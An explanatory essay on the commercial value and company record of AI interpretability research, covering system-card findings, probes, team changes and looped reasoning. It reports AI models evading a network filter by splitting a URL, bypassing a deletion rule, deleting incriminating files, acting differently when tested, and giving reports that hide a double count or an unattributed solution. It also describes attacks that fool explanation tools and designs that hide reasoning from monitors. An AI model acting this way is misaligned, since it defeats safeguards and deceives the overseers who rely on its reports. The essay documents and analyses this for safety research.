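Goodfire also reports halving a language model's hallucinations, or invented facts, a result almost any customer would understand. It used interpretability tools to detect signs of hallucination inside the model, then used what they detected to guide further training. Suppose a company's model makes a million factual claims a year, 10 percent of them are false, and each false claim costs $5 to correct. Halving the errors would save $250,000 a year. The company could measure this saving without knowing how Goodfire had achieved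 it, and would presumably switch to any supplier that offered the same improvement for less. The customer here is paying for a more accurate model, which interpretability helps to produce.

The largest reported offer came from another AI developer, OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, adds that, according to unnamed sources, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. The two companies didn't reach a deal because Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more if it stayed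 independent and had several developers as customers.

If this account is right, OpenAI became willing to pay a great deal for diagnosis once it had a serious problem. It may also have wanted to keep a rare group of specialists away from its rivals. The reported timing fits the first motive but doesn't rule out the second.

OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire's researchers study its models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of its findings. IT之家 mentions no fee, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under a White House accord, so some of this demand probably comes from politics.

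### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Prima Mente, a neuroscience AI company, had a better reason than most customers to ask how its model works. The model, Pleiades, uses DNA fragments from a patient's blood to predict whether the patient has a neurodegenerative disease. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89 percent success rate, or 97 percent when combined with protein tests.

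A hospital might be satisfied with an accurate prediction, but Prima Mente also wanted to know what in the blood indicated Alzheimer's. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that Prima Mente faced thousands of possible biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease, and could test only some of them in the laboratory. An accurate prediction alone couldn't show which ones to test. The company wanted to validate specific biomarkers on the way to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and to find targets for new drugs.

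In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers first used probes and found that the model's internal activity contained accurate information about the length of each DNA fragment. It also contained information about methylation, chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Since probes couldn't show which information the model relied on, the team also trained a sparse autoencoder and traced the model's predictions back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance at detecting Alzheimer's, and all nine closely followed fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation.

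The team then tested the idea without the large model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 most consistently useful. They combined these into a score for each person using a simple formula, which they developed on data from 81 people and tested on 25 others from a separate study.

Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, the formula gives the person with the disease the higher score 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A similar formula that used methylation instead was right 55 percent of the time, and one that combined fragment length, methylation and the types of cell the DNA came from was right 84 percent of the time. The combined formula did no better than guessing on Parkinson's patients, so it may be detecting something specific to Alzheimer's.

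To see what such a finding could be worth, suppose checking one candidate in the laboratory costs $20,000. Checking all 2,478 would cost about $50 million, and checking the 11 would cost $220,000. Prima Mente would never have checked them all, but it might well have followed the earlier research and spent its first few million dollars on methylation.

The evidence is still thin. With only 25 people in the test, the plausible range is 56 to 95 percent for the fragment-length formula and 29 to 79 percent for methylation, so the two overlap a good deal. Goodfire's researchers also acknowledge that the signal the model relies on might not come from the disease. For example, fragment length could reflect how a clinic collected or stored its blood samples. It would then be useless as a biomarker, but learning this would be just as useful, because a test that depends on one clinic's methods could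 fail at another.

Even here, only some uses depend on the explanation. GEN reports that Pleiades is already part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, where it helps sort patients with suspected disease. Doctors can compare its predictions with later diagnoses without knowing what the predictions are based on. The explanation matters more to the people choosing experiments and designing drugs, but they may need to buy it only once, since anyone at Prima Mente can read a formula with 11 measurements without Goodfire's help.

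Goodfire gives away some of its other scientific work. Its *Life Sciences* page offers an open database of interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a public collection that researchers use to judge whether a variant causes disease. The database may be useful and attract paying partners, but its existence doesn't show that anyone would have bought it.

### Telling a faithful explanation from a persuasive one

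Unlike Prima Mente, most buyers can't check an explanation in their own laboratory, and the available tools don't make checking easy. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (D'Ercoli, Abulikemu et al., 2026) reports that existing attribution methods often disagree with one another and produce unstable explanations. The paper is about language models for clinical uses such as predicting the progression of Alzheimer's. A hospital that bought two such tools could get different explanations for the same patient, with no obvious way to tell which was right.

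A dishonest seller could provide misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues attacked two popular attribution methods, which alter a person's data and measure how the model's predictions change. The altered data often looks unlike any real person's, so the researchers built a model that could recognise it. The model decided by race when the data looked real and by a harmless factor when it looked altered. The attribution methods often identified the harmless factor as the basis for the model's decisions. A lender with such a model could show a regulator a reassuring explanation for racist decisions.

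Language models can produce misleading explanations without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with sensible-sounding arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. A customer who read only those arguments would have found them convincing.

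The economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a faithful explanation tool is worth $100,000 a year to a bank, and one that only sounds convincing is worth $20,000. If half the tools on sale are faithful but the bank can't tell which, it will pay at most $60,000 for any of them. If a faithful tool costs $70,000 to provide and the other kind costs $10,000, the sellers of faithful tools will leave the market. Once the bank realises this, it will pay no more than $20,000, and it won't get a faithful tool even though it would have paid more than the cost of providing one.

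A bank can check an explanation tool by treating each explanation as a prediction. If the tool attributes a loan refusal to low income, the bank can raise the income on the application and see whether the model now approves it. An independent assessor can run thousands of such checks, or the seller can promise a refund if the explanations fail them. These checks work fairly well for a loan decision that depends on a dozen entries, but much less well for a claim that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive its users, because the buyer doesn't know which situation would reveal one. Sellers therefore find it hardest to charge for the kind of interpretability that matters most for safety.

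### When testing is enough

Many buyers may not want an explanation, as long as the system works. People take paracetamol without a complete account of how it relieves pain, because trials and long experience show that it does. The FDA has authorised many medical devices that use neural networks, so it evidently doesn't require a full explanation of how a network reaches its results.

Testing is often a cheaper way to establish reliability than interpretability. If a model makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 realistic trials, a customer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below one in 1,000. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries could run those trials in an afternoon and would probably be happy with that result, so interpretability would add very little.

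The same arithmetic requires far more testing when mistakes are rare and disastrous. To show with equal confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, the customer needs 3 million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, which they won't if conditions change or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Amodei had roughly this problem in mind when he wrote that companies avoid AI in settings where a small number of mistakes could be very harmful. Knowing how a model reaches its answers could help a customer judge how it will behave in situations that no test has covered.

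But today's tools can't give that kind of assurance, as Nanda's objections to Cammarata's work suggest. If a power company asks for proof that a model will never shut down the grid, neither testing nor interpretability can provide it, so the company will probably keep a human in charge and wait. The customers with the most to gain from interpretability may therefore not be buying AI yet, while many of those already buying it can manage with tests.

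### What buyers have told researchers

Surveys find that more respondents express concern about explainability than report acting on it. In McKinsey's 2024 survey on the state of AI, 40 percent of respondents named explainability as a risk of adopting generative AI, but only 17 percent said they were working to reduce it. Some who named the risk but were not working on it may have seen no good way to reduce it, and others may have cared less than their answers suggest.

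The question is also too broad. Someone who worries about explainability may want to see the model's internal workings, or may just want a chatbot that links to the document it is quoting, which a developer can provide without any interpretability research. Neither McKinsey's percentages nor Anthropic's customer totals separate demand for interpretability from general trust in a supplier. A developer could measure that demand separately by offering the same model at two prices, with independently checked explanations only at the higher one, and counting how many banks and hospitals paid more.

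## What have the companies kept, and what have they dropped?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that every company building the most capable models now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. So no leading company has dropped interpretability altogether, but they have dropped particular methods, budgets and arrangements. Outsiders often have to guess whether the method failed, cost too much, or was dropped for something the company wanted more.

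### Looking inside Claude before a release

With each major Claude model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, describes a test with 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong. It never did, but in more than 80 percent of them it remarked that it might be in a test, so the result didn't show how it would behave with customers.

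Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of internal activity connected with tests and fiction. Some were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from a simpler method. The researchers gave the model two sentences, one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real, and subtracted the activity for the second from that for the first. They then suppressed one pattern at a time and ran the scenarios again.

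Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that suppressing any one of the patterns made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 percent of the scenarios. In one scenario, it deleted files that would have incriminated it. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehaviour, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the result. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

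Anthropic was partly reassured by a comparison with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the same 100 scenarios without suppression, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 9 percent with it. But a difference of two cases is too small to show that the new model was better. A test of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research is more reassuring. Suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's normal rate was over 40 percent. The ordinary tests had probably made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat better than it was, and Anthropic could not have learned this from the model's answers alone. It released the model and published the finding.

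A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as going along with harmful instructions. This could mean that the model would be easier to misuse in real life than in tests. It could also mean that the model spots suspicious requests partly by checking whether they are tests, in which case it would run the same check on real ones. thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it shouldn't be hard to test which explanation was right.

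Anthropic began to examine its next models' internals during training as well. *Section 4b*, from a set of unofficial notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated system that periodically sampled training transcripts and checked them for features linked to deception, cheating and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists some of the features, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

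By June 2026 the sampling had become nearly complete. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, the company ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Claude models sorted the transcripts that the probes flagged, and people read the worst ones.

Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring uncovered. This is the best evidence so far that interpretability has changed a model customers use, but the company doesn't say how many problems it fixed or whether ordinary tests would have caught them. It also says it never trained the model directly on the probes' scores, so the probes should still be useful as tests.

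The researchers examined the most worrying transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to use the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, but its next command split the web address into fragments so the filter wouldn't recognise it. The tool described the model's activity at that point as a trick to get round the filter.

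A careful reader might have noticed the trick from the command itself. The tool added some evidence that the model knew what it was doing, but this evidence is fairly weak because the tool can invent things. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions are not reliable readouts of the model's thoughts.

Some of the finds were lucky. A probe for boredom flagged a coding task in which the model had come across the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and presented the result without telling the user where it came from. Nothing in the task had forbidden this. Nobody would have designed a boredom probe to catch this behavior, so Anthropic can't infer from its success how many similar cases the other probes missed.

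The examination of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 was smaller. The main discussion of internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is about 4 pages long, compared with about 20 for Mythos 5. The team ran the natural language autoencoder over suspicious transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, and found six recurring themes. In one case, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would mention the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without a note. The tool's description of its internal activity included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. In another case, the model got round a rule that stopped it from deleting data, while its internal activity seemed to represent a permission that the user had never given.

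Anthropic considered Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, and it says it may leave out some laborious tests for models that don't advance the frontier. The shorter examination therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is losing interest. But the released version of Opus 5 could differ from the early version the team examined, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to shorten its examination of a more dangerous model too.

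Anthropic doesn't appear to have held back any model because of what its researchers found inside it. It limited Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, but the reason it gave was the model's ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This record could be because the models had no serious hidden faults, because Anthropic fixed such faults during training, or because it always found a reason to go ahead. Outsiders could better tell which explanation is right if the company announced beforehand which findings would stop a release.

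They would also need some confidence in the evaluators. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that the evaluators Anthropic uses are largely from the same model family as the model being tested. If Claude models share a blind spot, an evaluator built on Claude may agree with the model it is testing, and their agreement would be very weak evidence. The post argues that Anthropic was more confident in some of its conclusions than its methods justified, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

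### Cheap probes in products

Companies have also put probes into products, where they have to run on every conversation. Anthropic's first attempt at this kind of protection, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), didn't rely on interpretability. It used separate language models to read what users asked and what Claude answered. In tests, these models cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but needed 23.7 percent more computing power. For the hypothetical lab that spends $4 billion a year on answering customers, that would add about $950 million a year.

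In January 2026, Anthropic described a cheaper version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe screens each conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Anthropic said the system needs about 1 percent more computing, or $40 million for the same lab, and wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Testers found one high-risk weakness in about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks.

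The same month, Google DeepMind described a different problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*. Probes that worked on short requests often failed on long ones. If a user buries a 100-word request for help with a cyberattack in 100,000 words of ordinary code, a probe that averages its readings over the whole text gives the request a weight of only one in a thousand. New designs that gave more weight to the strongest readings helped, but the probes also needed more varied training examples to handle jailbreaks and long conversations. Pairing a probe with a language model that checks the uncertain cases gave the best results for the money. Google used these findings when it added probes to the public version of Gemini.

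Both companies had clear reasons to keep these probes. Much of the benefit goes to the company, since a customer who uses its model to build a weapon could expose it to expensive lawsuits and badly damage its reputation. The probes also do much of the same monitoring as a far more expensive system. But they are designed to detect kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of. A company could run them on every conversation and still know very little about what its model would do on its own initiative.

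### Why DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team gave its reasons in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The change was narrower than the general retreat from mechanistic interpretability that Hendrycks and Hiscott described.

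The team had tried to use sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. It hoped that a detector built from meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a feature that really stood for harmful intent should respond however the user phrased the request. The team trained detectors on some collections of prompts and tested them on others, including jailbreaks.

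An ordinary probe, which could use all of the model's activity at one point, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. A detector that combined about 20 features did well enough on the familiar prompts but still fell behind the probe on unfamiliar ones, where the autoencoder was supposed to help most. The team then trained the autoencoder further on chat data, which closed about half the gap.

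This is the clearest case on record of a company dropping a method because it didn't work well enough. Probes, the alternative, worked better than autoencoders and take far less computing. Anyone with labelled examples can train a probe in minutes.

The test did favour probes, because the team already knew what it was looking for and had examples of it. The team accepted that a sparse autoencoder might be more useful when nobody knows what is wrong with a model, and thought autoencoders could still help researchers explore. A few months later, autoencoder features helped Anthropic's researchers find out what had changed in Sonnet 4.5 during training. But when they suppressed patterns in longer automated tests, one of the two patterns with the broadest effects came from a simpler method, subtracting the model's activity on one sentence from its activity on another.

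DeepMind didn't abandon the tools either. In December 2025 it released what Axios calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, many of them sparse autoencoders. Outside researchers can use them to study Google's open models. A company can therefore give a method lower priority in its own research and still spend heavily on making it available to others.

The same month, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind explained their new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had become less hopeful about reverse-engineering a whole network. They proposed to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a task that can show measurable progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, such as reading the chain of thought or asking the model a question. If those methods solve the problem, researchers don't need to reverse-engineer the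 network.

That makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves with explanations that only look good. It also favours problems on which they can measure progress fairly soon. Many of these, such as detecting harmful prompts, would also appeal to a company interested in profit. Nanda's team chose its approach for scientific reasons, as far as anyone can tell, but the results may make it easier to defend in a budget meeting than a ten-year attempt to understand everything in a network.

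### Potts on the sceptics

Five months after DeepMind's announcement, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts replied to the field's critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He wrote it for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organised, where the audience was friendly, but he conceded more than one might expect.

Some critics say that nobody will ever understand large networks in a useful way. Potts answers that people built these networks and can inspect every part of them, while biologists keep studying systems that nobody designed. This is a good reason to try, but it isn't much evidence that the work will succeed, since a system can be completely open to inspection and still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

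Potts disagrees with other critics who say that interpretability hasn't improved AI models, and lists several cases in which he thinks it has. In 2013, researchers found a better image classifier with the help of a method for showing what a classifier responded to. Research on induction heads led to new architectures, including H3. He adds that engineers learned how to handle long texts partly by studying how models represent the position of each word. He counts all careful analysis of how networks learn as interpretability "in a broad sense". But if the term covers nearly everything a thoughtful engineer does, these successes don't show that a company needs a separate interpretability team.

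Potts also discusses the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. If interpretability leads only to clever, specialised designs, scale should make them obsolete. Potts replies that interpretability can also show which simple design will scale, as he thinks it did for word positions.

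Potts discusses safety last and calls it the hardest objection. He thought interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering after an update in spring 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the fault by looking inside the network. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on huge amounts of hostile testing for now. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expected such tests to stop working as models were used for more important things.

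Both halves of that judgement have held up fairly well. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 came out the next month, and its monitoring of Mythos 5 led to fixes, so Potts could cite both today. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's efforts to stress-test its models' alignment, wrote that auditing them was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. His employer markets itself on safety, but he was admitting that its current methods were under strain.

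Horvitz and West warned more broadly in 2026 that understanding of AI is falling behind its capability. This can happen even if companies cut nothing. Suppose the behaviour that researchers need to explain doubles every year, while the amount they can explain grows by half. After three years, the share they can explain will have fallen to 42 percent of what it was at the start, even though their output has more than tripled. On these assumptions, a company that keeps its interpretability team the same size falls behind even faster.

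Potts' advice to the field was partly commercial. He wanted researchers to make more concrete improvements to models, develop deeper theory, and "diversify away from AI safety". Following this advice might well attract money and talented people, but researchers would then be choosing to speed up the shift towards performance that plex and others worry about, which they had not chosen before.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

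OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and interpretability was part of the plan. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, a fifth of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI seems not to have provided even that. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune's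 *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the team never received anything close to its share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

The team lost out to other priorities, and nobody at OpenAI claimed that its methods had failed. Computing power was scarce, and any chips the team used couldn't be used to train or run products. Leike had just resigned in frustration, so he wasn't neutral, but the reported refusals fit his account.

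OpenAI kept some of the research. It published a study of sparse autoencoders in GPT-4 in June 2024, when the team that had done much of the work no longer existed, and its work on sparse models in November 2025. But it had dropped a commitment about the amount of resources it would provide. Such a promise is easy to make when the resources aren't due until later, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping this one until people left the company and talked.

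### Google moves its safety testers

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and staff discussions. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users, according to a summary of the report in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

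Some staff feared they would lose access to the people developing Gemini and then no longer know which questions to ask. Several asked to move to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff worried about their independence and their ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

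Google said that moving its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind would bring its responsibility teams closer together and strengthen their influence on its products. Helen King, an executive responsible for this work, also gave assurances about the team's access, computing power, staffing and freedom to publish (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). If Google keeps to these assurances, the team could do much the same work under a different boss.

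Google had argued for the opposite arrangement in April 2024, when its *Building for our AI future* announced that some of its responsible AI teams were moving into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 90 safety staff moved out of DeepMind may not be the same people, but if closeness to the models was a good reason to move safety staff in, moving these 90 out has a disadvantage.

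OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that an earlier team in global affairs, the small group that served as Google's main internal ethics watchdog, lost its leader and was restructured in early 2024. Google said then, too, that the work would continue in a stronger form.

Competition may have influenced the transfer, but nothing in these reports shows that Google moved the team to speed up Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced Demis Hassabis as DeepMind's chief three weeks before the transfer became public, and new chiefs often reorganise. In Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu describes his main focus as delivering Google's plans for Gemini and says the company must act with "absolute intention and velocity". He also says that the mission to build AI responsibly hasn't changed.

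The case is also only indirect evidence about interpretability. None of the reports describes the 90 people as interpretability researchers, and Nanda was still leading interpretability work at DeepMind in the autumn. But someone has to act on what interpretability researchers find. If the people who judge a model's risks are further removed from the people who build it, a worrying result may take longer to reach anyone who can delay a release.

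### Counting papers

Single cases can mislead, so some researchers have looked at everything the companies publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to help identify the papers about safety and reliability, and to sort those into eight categories. Of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

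The researchers divided each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so that a joint paper counted only once. By this count, the companies published about 1,500 generative AI papers and the universities about 3,600, but company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Companies therefore have a large influence on which questions the field takes seriously.

The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Only universities still studied bias. Just 4 percent of the companies' papers, and 6 percent of the universities', dealt with the risks of products already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or errors in medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of this, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product does harm.

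They cite interpretability as an example of the imbalance, arguing that Anthropic hadn't invested enough in studying misuse. Anthropic announced work on understanding its models' inner workings while it was also documenting how criminals used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. The complaint was fair in early 2025. Anthropic later partly addressed it by adding probes to its products, which use interpretability to catch misuse as it happens.

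The categories are too broad for the main results to show whether companies were doing more or less interpretability research. The model used to sort the papers, o3-mini, may also have made mistakes. If it mistook 2 percent of the other 8,261 papers for safety research, about 165 of the 1,178 papers counted as safety research wouldn't belong there. Strauss and colleagues also leave out system cards, so if Anthropic examined every transcript in a model's training and described the work over 20 pages of a system card, its total wouldn't change.

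The count also depends on companies publishing at a steady rate. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Current and former researchers said it now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and made staff convince more people before publishing anything. A delay like that could make research seem to fall when it hadn't. If a team finishes two papers a month and the company starts holding each one for six months, the team publishes nothing for half a year, then resumes publishing two a month. A count that ended during those six months would make it look as if the team had closed.

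Papers can also mislead in the other direction. Anyone counting OpenAI's papers in June 2024 would have seen an impressive study of GPT-4's internals, but not that the company had dissolved its Superalignment team the month before. Publications show only the work that a company was funding a year or so earlier and was willing to share.

### What staff are free to say

Much of the rest of the record comes from employees. The public learned about the dispute over computing power at OpenAI through Leike's resignation, and about the fears over Google's transfer through staff messages. Contracts that stop people from criticising their employer therefore affect what the public can learn about safety research, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose.

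In October 2026, some DeepMind researchers in Britain discovered that their contracts barred them for life from criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* traces the dispute to two people who had resigned over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC about the restriction on 21 October. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said that it contained no exception for whistleblowing and that he had complained formally in September without result.

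Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion, and some worried that they couldn't warn the public about dangerous AI. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later, a spokesperson said Google had removed the lifetime restriction for new employees. It didn't change current employees' contracts, which still contained the clause that the executive had informally promised not to enforce.

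British law already cancels any term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. But the worker must reasonably believe that the information shows one of the failures listed in the law. An engineer who knew that a company had concealed a dangerous fault would probably be protected. An engineer who wanted to say that managers had cut the interpretability budget by half, or ignored a probe's warnings because a rival was about to release a model, would have a much weaker case. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but thought it would frighten people anyway.

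Neither Liguori nor Kirsch left because of interpretability, and there is no sign that Google used the clause to hide cuts to that research. OpenAI had similar terms until May 2024, when it dropped them after a public outcry. Its Superalignment team broke up the same month. The people who know best whether and why a company has cut interpretability research may have agreed not to discuss it.

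## What happened when less readable reasoning became cheaper?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the closest real case to the choice that the two hypothetical labs faced. OpenAI reportedly gave it recurrent depth, which improved its performance and let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has published measurements of the resulting loss of monitorability but has not definitively confirmed the design.

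### Why models wrote their reasoning down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, and the top layer produces the next token. Today's leading models have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explains the dispute for general readers. Within a single pass, information only moves upwards, so a result the model reaches at layer 90 can't return to layer 10 for more work.

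Suppose each layer can carry out one step of a calculation. A model with 100 layers then can't finish a 250-step problem in one pass. But it can write down how far it has got, and whatever it writes goes back in at the bottom for the next pass, so it can finish in three. (Real layers don't correspond to steps this neatly.)

Developers trained models to write such notes because the notes made them better at mathematics and programming. Developers didn't have to train for readability, since a model first learns to predict human writing and then tends to keep using words in their ordinary sense. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, calls this a "happy coincidence" in The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

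Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful to a monitor. On a hard enough task, the model can't succeed without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks it often does so anyway, but a monitor can rely less on this because the model could lose the tendency. If sabotage takes long planning, some of the planning has to pass through the text. Even so, the text might contain only the parts that look innocent, and some harmful actions take very little thought.

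### How a loop replaces some of the writing

Recurrent depth, also called looping, sends a layer's output back to an earlier layer without the model writing any text in between. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a four-layer model. In the ordinary version, text passes through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model writes a token. In the looped version, layer 3 sends its output back to layer 2 twice, so the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The model does eight layers' worth of work with four layers' worth of parameters. The information in the loop is a list of numbers, thousands long in a real model, and researchers can't yet read such lists reliably. Reasoning in this form is nicknamed "neuralese".

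*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looping can make a model considerably more efficient, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Each loop takes computing power, but a model that thinks longer before each token may need fewer tokens. Suppose a 100-layer model writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, which means running a layer 100,000 times. A looped version that runs 200 layers for each token but needs only 400 tokens runs a layer 80,000 times. It is 20 percent cheaper, and a monitor has 60 percent less text to read. If the looped version needed 600 tokens, it would cost 20 percent more than the original. In this example, the saving comes entirely from the reduction in readable text.

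Looping is limited because a repeated layer applies the same knowledge again, while an additional layer has room for new knowledge. Astral Codex Ten asked Fable, an Anthropic model, to compare them. Fable guessed that doubling a model's depth with loops would gain about 3 percent of the improvement from one model generation to the next, against about 25 percent with real layers. This is only an AI model's guess, but if it is roughly right, a developer that adds a loop gives up some readability for a modest gain, which can still decide which product customers buy.

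Researchers measure the hidden part of the work by its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, credits the idea to Google DeepMind researchers and has proposed a precise version. The simplest count multiplies layers by loops:

| Design | Layers between readable tokens |
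|---|---|
| 60 layers, no loop | 60 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 120 |
| 120 separate layers, no loop | 120 |
| 60 layers, run for 1,000 steps without writing | 60,000 |

By this count, running 60 layers twice hides no more reasoning than building 120 layers, which any developer could have done without objection. The last design is the one safety researchers fear. It resembles a scaled-up COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta in which a model feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of writing out its reasoning.

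"Layer" is a loose term, so Redwood's precise version counts elementary operations. For an ordinary transformer the depth is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ *h* + log₂ *t* + 17)

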